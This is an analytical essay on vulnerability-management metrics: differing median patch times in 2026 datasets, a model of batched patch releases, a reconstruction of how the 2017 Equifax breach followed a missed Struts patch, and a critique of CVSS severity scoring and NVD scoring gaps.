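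Risk Mass measures exposure time, not risk, despite its name. Like a simple count of instances, it ignores how important each machine is, and it counts a day with few attacks the same as a day during a wave of attacks. The total also rises when a company buys more machines. Exposure-days per machine, reported separately for the most important systems, would be easier to compare from year to year.

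### Nine days, 43 days or 87 days

Three large datasets published in 2026 measure different things and give very different median times to patch the flaws in CISA's catalog. Qualys found a median of 9 days. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study to which Qualys supplied data, gives 43 days, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026). *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), from the credit-rating agency Moody's, gives 87 days.

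| Source | Clock | What it times | Unfinished cases | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys | First detection to closure | One CVE on one machine | Left out | 9 days |
| Verizon | Detection to full patching | One CVE across an organisation | Apparently left out | 43 days |
| Moody's | First detection from outside to disappearance from outside scans | A flaw visible from the internet | Included | 87 days |

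Qualys analysed 1.01 billion records, each representing one instance, from four reporting years that ran from November to October. The last year, ending in October 2025, had 527.3 million records, of which 480.2 million were closed. The 9-day median covers only the closed records. Qualys also removed records that its customers had marked as ignored or disabled, so some formally accepted risks are probably missing too.

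Qualys' survival curve counts days from CISA's listing and includes instances that are still open. In the last year, 68.1% of instances were open at day 7 and 35.0% at day 28. If the curve fell evenly between those points, half were still open at about day 18. The median for closed instances alone, also counted from CISA's listing, was 13 days.

Verizon's figure measures how long organisations take to fix a flaw on every affected machine. CyberScoop quotes it as the median time for a vulnerability to be "fully patched". More than 13,000 organisations had fully remediated only 26% of their vulnerabilities from the catalog, down from 38% a year earlier. The median organisation had 16 of these vulnerabilities to patch, which shows that Verizon counted each CVE once per organisation, not once per affected machine. *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), by the security vendor Zafran,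 reports that 16% were wholly unremediated, which leaves 58% that organisations had fixed on some machines but not others.

The 43-day figure presumably describes only the 26% of cases in which the organisation finished. It can hardly be a median over all the cases, because the survival curve has not yet fallen to half, so there is no survival median for all of them.

Moody's studied about 9,500 companies and other borrowers using data from its affiliate Bitsight, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems. The 87 days is the time until half of the exploited flaws were no longer visible from outside. The time was 107 days for flaws not in the catalog and 59 days for those used in ransomware attacks. Bitsight cannot see whether anyone installed a patch. Moody's treats a flaw as closed if the scans do not find it for 15 days, so a new firewall rule or a disconnected server can look like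 a repair.

Moody's median is longer partly because it includes flaws that are still open. The kind of machine also matters. Bitsight sees internet-facing systems such as firewalls and gateways, and it tracks only about 35% of the catalog. Qualys also sees office computers, which are easier to update automatically. In a separate group of 52 exploited flaws, Qualys found median repair times consistently under 14 days for office computers and the programs on them, but 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE network software and 125 days for one in Oracle's WebLogic application server. Averaging laptops and network equipment together therefore hides how long each takes to patch.

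News coverage often misstates these definitions. Poireault (2026) writes in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that half of the exploited flaws were unfixed three months after disclosure, but Moody's counts from first detection. Bitsight often needs days or weeks to start detecting a new flaw, so measuring from disclosure would usually give a longer time. Atkinson reports Verizon's 43-day median as a mean.

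Moody's first published the 87-day figure in March, in *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (2026), and repeated it in April and October without a new measurement. Poireault notes that the October report relied on data from February and that Moody's warned that repair times might have changed since.

### Did companies get slower in 2025?

Qualys' four years of data show steady improvement at day 28 until 2024, then a reversal.

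| Year ending in October | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |
| Still open at day 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Instances open at day 28 (millions) | 30.6 | 42.0 | 79.8 | 184.3 |
| Median days from detection to closure, closed instances only | 11 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean days from detection to closure, closed instances only | 79.5 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 23.6 |

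The number of instances open at day 28 rose sixfold over the four years, while the share open at day 28 fell from 44.6% to 35.0%, so the increase came entirely from growth in the number of records. Some of that growth reflects wider coverage, although Qualys says the number of organisations grew only modestly. The first year is a weak baseline because CISA had only just launched the catalog. Both the count and the share rose from 2024 to 2025, which is a more informative comparison.

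Qualys concludes that companies were patching as fast as ever in 2025 but had too much to patch. Verizon also blames the volume, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). This explanation is plausible, but Qualys bases its claim about speed on the 9-day median and the falling mean, which both leave out unfixed instances.

The 2025 data had 47.1 million of those, and the 2024 data had 10.7 million. If, for illustration, all of them eventually closed after an average of 200 days, the mean would rise from 23.6 to about 39 days for 2025 and from 32.0 to about 38 days for 2024, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

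The end of Qualys' curve is uncertain for a related reason. Qualys reports that 47.3 million instances, or 9%, were still unresolved after twelve months, at day 364. But flaws that CISA listed in the last months of the reporting year had been in the catalog for less than 364 days when Qualys published its analysis in May 2026. The figure is also almost identical to the 47.1 million instances open when observation ended, which suggests that Qualys counted many instances as open at day 364 without observing them for that long. Some of them may have closed since.

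News reports say Verizon's median time to full patching rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, but the two figures may not cover the same flaws. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), the 32 days referred to flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors internet attacks, gives the median for all catalog flaws in that report as 38 days. If the 43 days covers all catalog flaws, the like-for-like increase is 5 days instead of 11, unless Verizon recalculated the earlier figure.

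Verizon and Qualys also suggest that patching may have reached a natural limit. In each of the four years, between 58% and 64% of instances were still open a week after detection. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) repeats Verizon's description of this as a possible "speed of light" for vulnerability remediation and concludes that companies need to automate the work. Abbasi heads threat research at Qualys, which sells automated remediation products.

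The counts can be accurate even if the company publishing them profits from alarm, and Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) confirms that Verizon also received remediation data from a competitor. But a stable average over four years does not establish a limit. The share still open seven days after CISA's listing fell from 70.7% to 60.0% in one year before rising again. In the last year, organisations also closed 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaws. Qualys attributes these early fixes to deliberate use of threat intelligence, though ordinary monthly updates would also close many flaws before a listing.

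### The same mean on different release schedules

Even a mean that includes every instance does not show whether fixes arrive steadily or in batches. Suppose ten new instances appear each day and wait an average of 30 days. By Little's law, the average backlog is 300. If staff install fixes continuously, the backlog stays near 300. If they install all the fixes together every 60 days, it climbs from 0 to 600 and then drops back to 0. Both schedules produce the same number of exposure-days, but an attacker who arrives just before a batch is installed finds twice as many open flaws as under continuous patching.

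Omelchenko (July 2026) models the effect of releasing patches in batches when attackers adapt. In the model, attackers move towards whichever technique the current defences handle worst, and defenders adjust in response. Small disturbances die away as long as "residual pressure", a score for what attackers can still do despite the defences, stays below a limit. Above the limit, they grow from one release to the next. Batches lower the limit because machines keep outdated defences until the release and then all change together.

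If staff release fixes every *T* days and each release clears a share *α* of the waiting backlog, the mean wait is

*m* = *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *α*)/*α*

The first term is the average wait for the next release, and the second is the extra wait for fixes that miss it. Omelchenko chose *T* and *α* so that the mean was always 30 days, and added 15 days for work such as detection, approval and testing.

| Release schedule | Share of backlog cleared each time | Limit on residual pressure | Reduction from continuous |
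|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | n/a | 2.767 | n/a |
| Every 15 days | 40% | 2.732 | 1.3% |
| Every 30 days | 67% | 2.623 | 5.2% |
| Every 45 days | 86% | 2.449 | 11.5% |
| Every 60 days | 100% | 2.286 | 17.4% |

In the main example, residual pressure is between 2.657 and 2.756, just below the limit for continuous patching and well above the limit for 60-day releases. A company that looked only at its 30-day mean would conclude that it was keeping up with attackers, but under the model of its actual schedule, it is falling behind.

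Omelchenko chose the scores in these hypothetical examples to produce this result and used no real company's data. The reductions are also not changes in the probability of a break-in. They are fairly stable under different assumptions about how fast attackers adapt. As that speed varies from a quarter of the base value to four times it, the reduction ranges from about 12% to 17% for 60-day releases and from about 3% to 8% for monthly ones.

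Updating groups of machines at different times, as many companies do, makes little difference in the model. Splitting a monthly release into eight evenly spaced groups only changes the reduction from 5.2% to 5.0%, because each machine still has a month between releases. When a system is already close to the limit, staggering can make matters worse.

Omelchenko also advises companies to measure emergency and routine fixes separately. A mean of 30 days could come from 20 emergency fixes that took 2 days each and 80 routine fixes that took 37. If the emergency fixes slowed to 10 days and the routine ones sped up to 35, the mean would still be 30, but the most urgent flaws would stay open five times as long.

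## Equifax 2017: how a missed patch led to a breach

Emergency deadlines only help if staff know which machines have the flaw. In 2017, staff at Equifax did not know which of their machines had it. Equifax is one of the three largest US credit bureaus, which collect people's financial histories and sell reports on them to lenders. Attackers got in through a web application that lacked a two-month-old patch and took personal data on nearly half of the US population.

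*Data Protection* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the fullest account of the attack. GAO relied on Equifax's officials and documents and on analysis by the company's security consultant, and did not independently check Equifax's controls. House committee staff and a Senate investigations subcommittee later examined how Equifax managed its patches. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed a complaint in 2019, but Equifax settled, so no court tested the allegations.

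### From the patch to the breach

The flaw, CVE-2017-5638, was in Apache Struts, an open-source framework for building web applications. It let an attacker run commands on a server over the internet. Equifax used Struts in its online dispute portal, where people upload documents to challenge errors in their credit files.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since patch release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Apache discloses the flaw and releases a patch | 0 |
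| 8 March | The government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, issues an alert | 1 |
| 9 March | Equifax's security staff order a patch within 48 hours | 2 |
| 10 March | Outsiders scan Equifax's systems and find the vulnerable portal | 3 |
| 15 March | Equifax's own scan misses the portal | 8 |
| 13 May | Attackers enter the portal and begin taking data | 67 |
| 29 July | Equifax discovers the intrusion | 144 |
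| 30 July | Equifax takes the portal offline | 145 |
| 7 September | Equifax announces the breach | 184 |

The outsiders who found the portal in March used ready-made attack software to get in and confirmed that they could run commands, but took no data. GAO describes the May entry as a separate incident and does not establish whether the same people carried out both.

The estimated number of victims grew as the investigation continued. Equifax first announced that the breach affected more than 143 million Americans, according to *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence* (2018), by House Oversight and Science Committee Democrats. GAO reported at least 145.5 million victims in the United States and nearly a million abroad, and the FTC later put the total at about 147 million. The stolen data included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, most of which people cannot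 easily change.

In July 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and most US states. Of this, $300 million was for affected consumers, $175 million for the states and $100 million for a civil penalty. Equifax would add up to $125 million if the consumer fund ran out, bringing the maximum to $700 million. Besides the settlement, Equifax had to pay for the investigation, its lawyers and rebuilding its security.

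### Why the order and the scan both failed

Equifax's policy required staff to patch critical flaws within 48 hours. Senate investigators found that the internal alert about Struts went to more than 400 employees, but not to the developer who knew that the portal used Struts. The developer's manager received the alert and did not forward it. Equifax officials told GAO that the mailing list was out of date and that the people responsible for installing the patch never got the notice.

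The scan should have caught this mistake. But according to the FTC, Equifax had no accurate inventory of its internet-facing systems that ran Struts, so its staff did not know where to run the scanner. Equifax must have known about the portal, a public website that its customers used, but it had no reliable record of the software the portal ran.

The order and the scan therefore shared a weakness, although they looked like independent safeguards. With a bad inventory, the scan is likely to miss the same systems as the order. If each had a 10% chance of missing a system, both would miss it 1% of the time if their failures were independent, but a bad inventory can bring the joint failure rate close to 10%.

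### The 2015 audit

Equifax had known about weaknesses in its patching for about two years. It adopted a written patching policy in 2015 and then had its internal auditors examine how well staff followed it. According to the Senate subcommittee, the auditors found a backlog of more than 8,500 vulnerabilities with overdue patches. More than 1,000 of these were on systems outsiders could reach, and the auditors rated them medium, high or critical.

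The auditors also found that Equifax was slow to install patches, had no comprehensive inventory of its systems and ran what they called an "honor system", in which nobody reliably checked that staff had installed patches. Equifax did no follow-up audit before the breach, and the Senate investigators concluded that it had not fixed several of the problems.

The auditors' count of 8,500 is probably the best evidence in the Equifax case for using a backlog as a risk indicator. The count was high, it included many flaws on exposed systems, and a breach through an unpatched flaw followed. But one company's experience cannot show how often a backlog of that size leads to a breach, because other companies may have had similar backlogs without being breached. The auditors' written findings also described the later failure more closely than the count did. From the count alone, a reader would have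 concluded that Equifax needed to patch faster, but the findings about the inventory and the honor system showed that Equifax could miss a system altogether and not notice.

### Inside the network

The portal was connected to three databases. From there, the attackers searched other systems and found a store of personal data that also held unencrypted usernames and passwords. They used these to reach another 48 databases unrelated to the portal. Separating the databases from each other, a precaution known as segmentation, might have confined the attackers to the first three, but Equifax had not done this.

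The attackers ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal data. Equifax officials told GAO that normal operations would need far fewer, but the databases had no limit on how often a user could query them. The attackers removed the data in small amounts over encrypted connections, which made the transfers look like ordinary web traffic.

Equifax had a device that was supposed to inspect encrypted traffic, but it needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential with an expiry date, to read that traffic. The certificate had expired, and the device let the traffic through uninspected. GAO says this happened about 10 months before the breach, while the House investigators' full report says the device had been inactive for 19 months. These accounts put the expiry about half a year apart, but in both, the device was not inspecting encrypted traffic when the attackers arrived.

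On 29 July, an administrator replaced the certificate during routine checks. Inspection resumed, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. The attack had lasted about 76 days.

### What the metrics would have shown in April 2017

The investigators established that the portal was vulnerable in April and that Equifax's scan had missed it. Any account of how this would have affected the company's metrics is a reconstruction. Suppose 40 Equifax servers ran the vulnerable version of Struts, including one for the portal, and that staff knew about the other 39 and patched them all within 48 hours of the order, in an average of 1.5 days.

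| Measure for the Struts flaw, end of April | Reported | With the portal included |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | 0 | 1 |
| Mean time to patch, closed instances | 1.5 days | 1.5 days |
| Patched within 48 hours | 39 of 39 (100%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) |

The backlog and the compliance rate would both have looked perfect despite being wrong. The mean would have been correct as defined but useless as a warning. Even a survival curve would have missed the portal, because the scanner had no record of it.

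The mean could have stayed misleading even after the breach. Suppose the company counts the portal as closed on 30 July, when staff took it offline. Counting from the order of 9 March, the portal took 143 days to close, which raises the mean to about 5 days. But if the company counts from detection on 29 July, the portal took one day, so the mean falls slightly and the instance that led to the breach counts as one of the fastest repairs.

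The assumption that staff patched every known server on time is generous, given what the auditors had found in 2015. Equifax's company-wide figures for April 2017 may well have looked bad, and a large overdue backlog would have been a fair warning about its patching in general, but it would not have directed anyone to the portal. If the backlog was still 8,500, a scanner that found the portal would have raised it to 8,501. If Equifax had cut the backlog to 4,000, its board would have had reason to feel reassured even though the portal was just as vulnerable as before.

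A more useful figure would have been the share of internet-facing applications whose owners had confirmed that they had either installed the Struts patch or did not use Struts. A missing answer from the portal's owners would have been visible even though the scanner had found nothing. The figure could still have been wrong if an owner did not know what software the portal contained and answered incorrectly.

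Equifax could also have lost data with a perfect compliance rate. The 48-hour deadline ran until 11 March, and outsiders found the portal on 10 March, although they took nothing.

### Was the missed patch the cause?

Equifax's former chief executive, Richard Smith, told Congress in October 2017 that an employee had failed to pass on the instruction to patch and that a scanner had then failed to find the flaw. The company had just dismissed a senior manager for not forwarding the alert. By this account, the breach happened because a few specific mistakes left the flaw unpatched.

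The attackers entered through the Struts flaw in May, more than two months after the patch came out, so installing the patch even a month late would have closed that route in time. Senate investigators compared Equifax with its two main competitors, Experian and TransUnion, which received the same public warning and avoided a breach. Both kept inventories of their systems, scanned more often than Equifax and used software to verify that patches were in place. The comparison covers only three companies and does not show whether attackers tried equally hard to get into each one.

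The second half is weaker. A process that can leave a public website vulnerable for months because one email wasn't forwarded was already unsafe, and the auditors had said much the same in 2015. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which presents a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff, calls the breach "entirely preventable". That can be true even if patching wasn't the only way to prevent it.

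GAO reports that Equifax identified four major factors in the breach: the failure to identify the vulnerable portal, the failure to detect the attackers, the lack of segmentation, and the poor control of passwords and other sensitive data. Only the first explains how the attackers got in. A valid certificate would not have kept them out, but it would probably have shortened the attack considerably, since the administrator noticed the intrusion soon after inspection resumed. Equifax might still have lost some data, because the attackers began extracting it on the first day.

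Segmentation and encrypted passwords would probably have limited which databases the attackers could reach. Either control alone might have kept them out of the other 48, but this is too uncertain to say that each failure was necessary for the attackers to get in. GAO's account does not include how many people's data were in the first three databases, so it is hard to estimate how much smaller the breach would have been.

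The missed patch was therefore necessary for this break-in, but the size of the breach depended heavily on the other failures. Time to patch and the backlog relate only to how attackers get in. Equifax could have patched every known flaw within 48 hours and still had plaintext passwords, connected databases and a broken traffic inspector.

Patching Struts might not have kept the attackers out for good. In 2020, the US Justice Department charged four members of China's military with the theft, and attackers with military backing could have looked for another way in. Two years before the breach, the auditors had counted more than 1,000 flaws overdue for patching on systems that outsiders could reach.

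## CVSS severity scores and their critics

Equifax's auditors rated its overdue flaws medium, high or critical. Many companies now take such ratings from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council developed the system, and FIRST, the association of security response teams, owns and maintains it.

Most people quote the base score. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* defines it as a flaw's severity according to characteristics that stay constant over time, assuming the reasonable worst case across the environments where the software runs. A flaw's base score therefore stays the same after the first attack, and it is the same on a test machine as on a server that holds model weights. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or higher are critical.

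### How a flaw gets 9.8

In version 3.1, a rater makes eight choices about the flaw. Seven of them have numerical weights:

| Metric | What the rater decides | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
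| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How badly the attack damages each | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eighth, scope, is whether the attack can affect components beyond the security boundary of the vulnerable one. If it cannot, the scope is "unchanged", and the formula is:

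Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

The score is zero if the impact is zero. When the scope is changed, FIRST uses a different impact formula, assigns higher weights to required privileges, and multiplies the total by 1.08.

The Struts flaw at Equifax let anyone on the internet run commands on a server without logging in. A flaw of that kind gets the worst value for every metric in the table:

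- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Total = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

### Version 4.0

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in 2023. It replaces the scope metric with separate ratings of the damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems, and it drops the weighted formula. According to the specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups. Experts compared examples from the groups, and FIRST used their answers to order the groups from least to most severe. Experts then chose the boundaries between medium, high and critical, and FIRST spread the groups over the scores available in each band. Within each group, milder combinations score slightly lower. The flaw that scores 9.8 in version 3.1 scores 9.3 in version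 4.0.

Users can refine the base score with two further sets of metrics. The threat metric records whether attackers are already using the flaw, attack code is public but no attacks are known, or neither has been reported. If the user leaves it blank, the score is the same as if attacks were under way. When there is only public attack code, a 9.3 falls to 8.9, which lowers the rating from critical to high.

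The environmental metrics describe the user's own systems. A company can record how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter on each machine, and can change the base metrics to reflect local protections. For example, it can mark a flaw as "local" if a firewall stops anyone from reaching it over the network. FIRST labels a score "CVSS-B" if it uses only the base metrics and "CVSS-BTE" if it also uses threat and environmental metrics.

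Version 3.1 already had optional metrics of both kinds, but many companies ignored them. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) reports that version 3 is still the most used and that version 4.0 has not been widely adopted.

### Do high scores predict attacks?

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested CVSS the way medical researchers study whether smoking causes lung cancer, by comparing patients with similar people who do not have the disease. They took 1,277 vulnerabilities for which the security company Symantec had recorded attacks, and compared them with samples from the 49,599 entries then in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Each sample had the same mix of effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as the attacked vulnerabilities. They repeated the draw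 400 times and checked how well a score of 6 or more identified the attacked vulnerabilities.

Selecting flaws with a CVSS score of 6 or more caught 92% of the attacked flaws but also 76% of the others. In a typical sample, Symantec had recorded attacks on 5.0% of the flaws that scored 6 or more and 1.4% of those that scored less. Information about criminals' tools helped far more. Among flaws that appeared in attack kits sold on the black market, the corresponding figures were 82% and 20%.

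The 3.5-point difference makes CVSS look worse than it is, because attacks on any given flaw are rare. The higher-scoring flaws were more than three times as likely to have been attacked. Allodi and Massacci's full dataset also allows a rough test of a "critical" threshold. Of the 7,026 flaws that scored 9 or more, 612 (8.7%) had recorded attacks, compared with 1.6% of the rest. A very high score was therefore of some use in predicting attacks. But if a company had patched only those flaws, 91% of the flaws it patched would have had no recorded attacks, and it would have left unpatched 665 of the 1,277 flaws that did.

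These results use version 2 of CVSS, and Symantec's records cover only attacks that its products recognised. The records largely miss attacks aimed at a single company, the kind a frontier AI developer may worry about most. The difference also disappeared or reversed when Allodi and Massacci additionally matched flaws by affected software, though they suspect this added a lot of noise.

Newer versions of CVSS still seem to predict exploitation poorly. Akhoundali and colleagues cite a study by Suciu and others that used the exploitability part of the score, in versions 2 and 3, to predict exploitation. At best, the predictions were correct for about 19% of the flaws flagged. Comparisons with EPSS, which was designed to predict exploitation, also suggest that CVSS predicts it poorly.

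### Different people, different scores

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four vulnerabilities each. They chose common types of flaw and focused on metrics that experienced raters had called difficult. For a Google Chrome flaw that attackers exploit through a malicious web page, about 70% of participants chose "network" as the attack vector and 30% chose "local". Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for every flaw tested, and their agreement was below 0.1 on a statistical scale where anything up to 0.2 counts as very poor.

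Such disagreements can move a flaw into another severity band. One of the flaws was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and the code runs in the browsers of people who visit it. In the survey, 58% thought this required user interaction, because the victim has to open the page, and the rest mostly did not. Suppose everyone agrees that an attacker can plant the code over the network, easily and without an account, and that it does limited damage to confidentiality and integrity. Version 3.1 then gives four possible scores:

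| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction required | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| No user interaction | 6.5 | 7.2 |

A company that counts flaws scoring 7.0 or more would include this one only if the rater chose the bottom right-hand corner.

Nine months later, 59 of the 196 participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 fell in a different severity band. Years of experience made no measurable difference to the quality of the ratings. Consulting FIRST's documentation helped, but about 30% of participants had never read it, and only 11 had taken FIRST's course on version 3.1.

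The survey probably exaggerates the disagreement. Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked difficult metrics, and participants saw only a short description of each flaw. At work they would know more and often have a colleague check the score. But a smaller test with randomly chosen flaws also found little agreement. For the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), three security specialists scored a random sample, with two of them rating each flaw. The two raters agreed on all eight metrics for 8 of 69 flaws, or 12%. The report describes this as the share of severity scores that were consistent, but two raters can disagree on a metric and still arrive at the same severity band. If raters agreed on each metric 77% of the time, independently of the others, they would agree on all eight about 12%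 of the time.

Random disagreement between raters partly cancels out in a count of critical flaws. In Wunder and colleagues' follow-up, 27 ratings moved up a band and 24 moved down, so the total severity hardly changed. A consistent difference between raters, like the one between Claude and the software maintainers in Project Glasswing, does not cancel out. A company that switched from one source of ratings to the other would immediately see a sharp change in its count.

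### Turning categories into numbers

CVSS gives high damage a weight of 0.56 and low damage 0.22, which implies that high damage is about two and a half times as bad, but the words "none", "low" and "high" only give an order. In a 2018 white paper, security researchers at Carnegie Mellon University objected that the formula had neither empirical nor theoretical justification. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021), an article by the same group, also criticises CVSS for ignoring context and danger to human life, for example from flaws in medical devices. Art Manion, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, describes himself in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) as a contributor to CVSS and a member of the FIRST group that maintains it.

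The choice of weights can decide which of two flaws scores higher. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a program's data without logging in, but not change or delete anything, has an impact of 3.60 and an exploitability of 3.89, so it scores 7.5. A flaw like Copy Fail, which gives full control to anyone with an ordinary account on the machine, has an impact of 5.87 and an exploitability of 1.83, so it scores 7.8. If the weight for a local attack were 0.45 instead of 0.55, the second flaw would score 7.4, below the first, even though local attacks would still rank below attacks from an adjacent network and above physical ones.

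Version 4.0 addresses part of this criticism by basing its ranking on experts' direct comparisons, but these are still opinions about severity, not data about attacks or losses. The distance between two scores has no fixed meaning in either version, so a company should not report average or total CVSS scores. Counting the flaws above a threshold is safer because it uses only their order, but under version 3.1 the disputed weights still determine which flaws are counted.

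### Too many ties at the top

Critical ratings are meant to show staff what to fix first, but many flaws often share the same score. In CVSS version 3.1, a flaw with unchanged scope is critical only if an attacker can exploit it over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, and only if it does high damage to at least two of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Every flaw that meets these conditions scores 9.1, 9.4 or 9.8. If a company has 200 open instances at 9.8 and time to fix 50 this week, staff cannot use the score to choose which 50.

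Scores are similarly crowded in older data. In Allodi and Massacci's dataset, 14% of all vulnerabilities scored 9 or more. Attackers could reach about 87% over a network, and about 95% required no authentication. Almost all the vulnerabilities had an exploitability subscore between 8 and 10, and Allodi and Massacci conclude that this subscore behaves more like a constant than a variable.

The same conditions keep some important flaws out of the critical band. The remote flaw that exposes all of a program's data scores 7.5 because it leaves integrity and availability intact. If that program is an inference server, the data may include the model weights, which an attacker can steal without changing or deleting them. Copy Fail would also fall below critical, at 8.8, even if a rater decided that it changed scope because an attacker could use it to break out of a container.

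### Severity, not risk

FIRST answers many of these objections by saying that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to measure risk. Users are supposed to add information about threats and their own systems. On this view, the base score's poor record at predicting attacks is not a flaw, because it was not designed to predict them.

The environmental metrics can correct some of these problems. If the company with the inference server records that confidentiality is highly important on that server, version 3.1 multiplies the confidentiality weight by 1.5. The impact of the data-exposing flaw then rises from 3.60 to 5.39, and its score rises from 7.5 (high) to 9.3 (critical). The score stays at 7.5 on a machine that holds no sensitive data if the company leaves the confidentiality requirement at its default.

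But the reply is optimistic about how people use CVSS. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 59% of participants used CVSS to prioritise vulnerabilities and 56% used it to assess risk, but only 55% used either of the optional scores at work. This practice came partly from official guidance. Allodi and Massacci point out that NIST told organisations to use base scores to help decide what to fix first, in a protocol that the US government required for certain security products. The government has since moved away from setting patch deadlines by CVSS score alone.

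The reply also undermines the case for using a count of critical flaws as a key risk indicator. Such an indicator has to rise when risk rises, but base scores, and therefore the count, stay the same when attackers start using a flaw. The count rises when researchers publish new critical flaws or the company buys more machines, and falls when staff install patches. It is a reasonable measure of the backlog of critical flaws, but a poor warning of an attack.

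A count of critical vulnerabilities is more useful when the scores include threat information. Suppose a company has 200 open instances that score 9.3 in CVSS version 4.0. Attackers are using the flaws behind 10 of them, while the other 190 have public attack code but no known attacks. Adding the threat metric lowers those 190 to 8.9, so the critical count drops from 200 to 10. If attackers then start using a flaw that accounts for 60 of the 190, the count rises to 70, which gives the board a reason to ask questions.

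Even this count misses some dangerous flaws. Version 4.0 scores assume ongoing attacks by default, so threat information can lower a score but never raise it. Copy Fail, for example, has a base score of 8.5 in version 4.0 and keeps that score while attackers are using it. The company also has to keep threat information current for every open CVE and describe its machines honestly. A manager with a target to meet could lower the count by declaring that confidentiality matters less on a few hundred servers, much as one could by accepting more risks. Once a company has good information about attacks, it can directly count the flaws that attackers are using, whatever their severity.

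### Missing and conflicting scores

A dashboard that counts flaws scoring 9.0 or more omits flaws that have no score. If 100 new CVEs affect a company, 80 have scores, and 12 of those are critical, the dashboard shows 12. The true figure could be from 12 to 32, and would be 15 if the same share of the unscored flaws were critical. A company can avoid false precision by publishing the number of unscored flaws beside the count.

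For years, many companies relied on NIST's National Vulnerability Database to fill such gaps. But NIST's contract for the work lapsed in February 2024. According to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, the number of entries waiting for analysis grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. The backlog grew even though NIST processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year.

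According to Akhoundali and colleagues' summary of its policy, since April 2026 NIST has analysed a CVE only if it is in CISA's catalog or affects software that the federal government uses or that NIST lists as critical. The database still lists all other CVEs, but as lowest priority, and anyone who wants one analysed has to email NIST. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that registered the CVE has supplied one.

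An entry waiting for NIST's analysis can still have a severity score from another organisation, so the backlog overstates the shortage of scores. The Office of Inspector General found that, as of August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE Program included severity scores with their submissions, and that CISA was scoring submissions that arrived without one. The more lasting problem for a company's count of critical flaws may be that different organisations now supply the scores.

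Severity ratings of the same flaw can differ greatly. In the blog post *CVSS is dead to us*, the maintainer of curl, a widely installed open-source program that transfers data over networks, complains that CISA scored a flaw 9.1 after the curl security team had rated it low because an attack needed an unusual set of circumstances. A company with the affected version on 2,500 machines would add 2,500 critical instances to its backlog if its scanner used CISA's score, and none if it used the curl team's rating.

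NIST's second score used to reveal some of these conflicts. NIST officials told the Office of Inspector General that the organisations submitting vulnerabilities may give biased scores, so an independent check is valuable. The office replied that NIST had produced no evidence of bias and that a software supplier may have non-public information about a flaw. Neither argument is enough to determine which scores are more accurate. But if a company compares its count of critical vulnerabilities in early 2026 with its count in late 2026, it may be comparing NIST's ratings with suppliers' ratings, and a fall could come entirely from the change of rater.

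Mixing CVSS versions can also distort backlog counts. The flaw that exposes all of a program's data over the network scores 7.5 in version 3.1 and 8.7 in version 4.0. A company that counts flaws scoring 8.0 or higher would see its backlog grow as suppliers moved to the new version, even if its machines stayed the same. To compare counts over time, it needs to use one version and a consistent order of preference among score sources, and recalculate past figures whenever it changes either.

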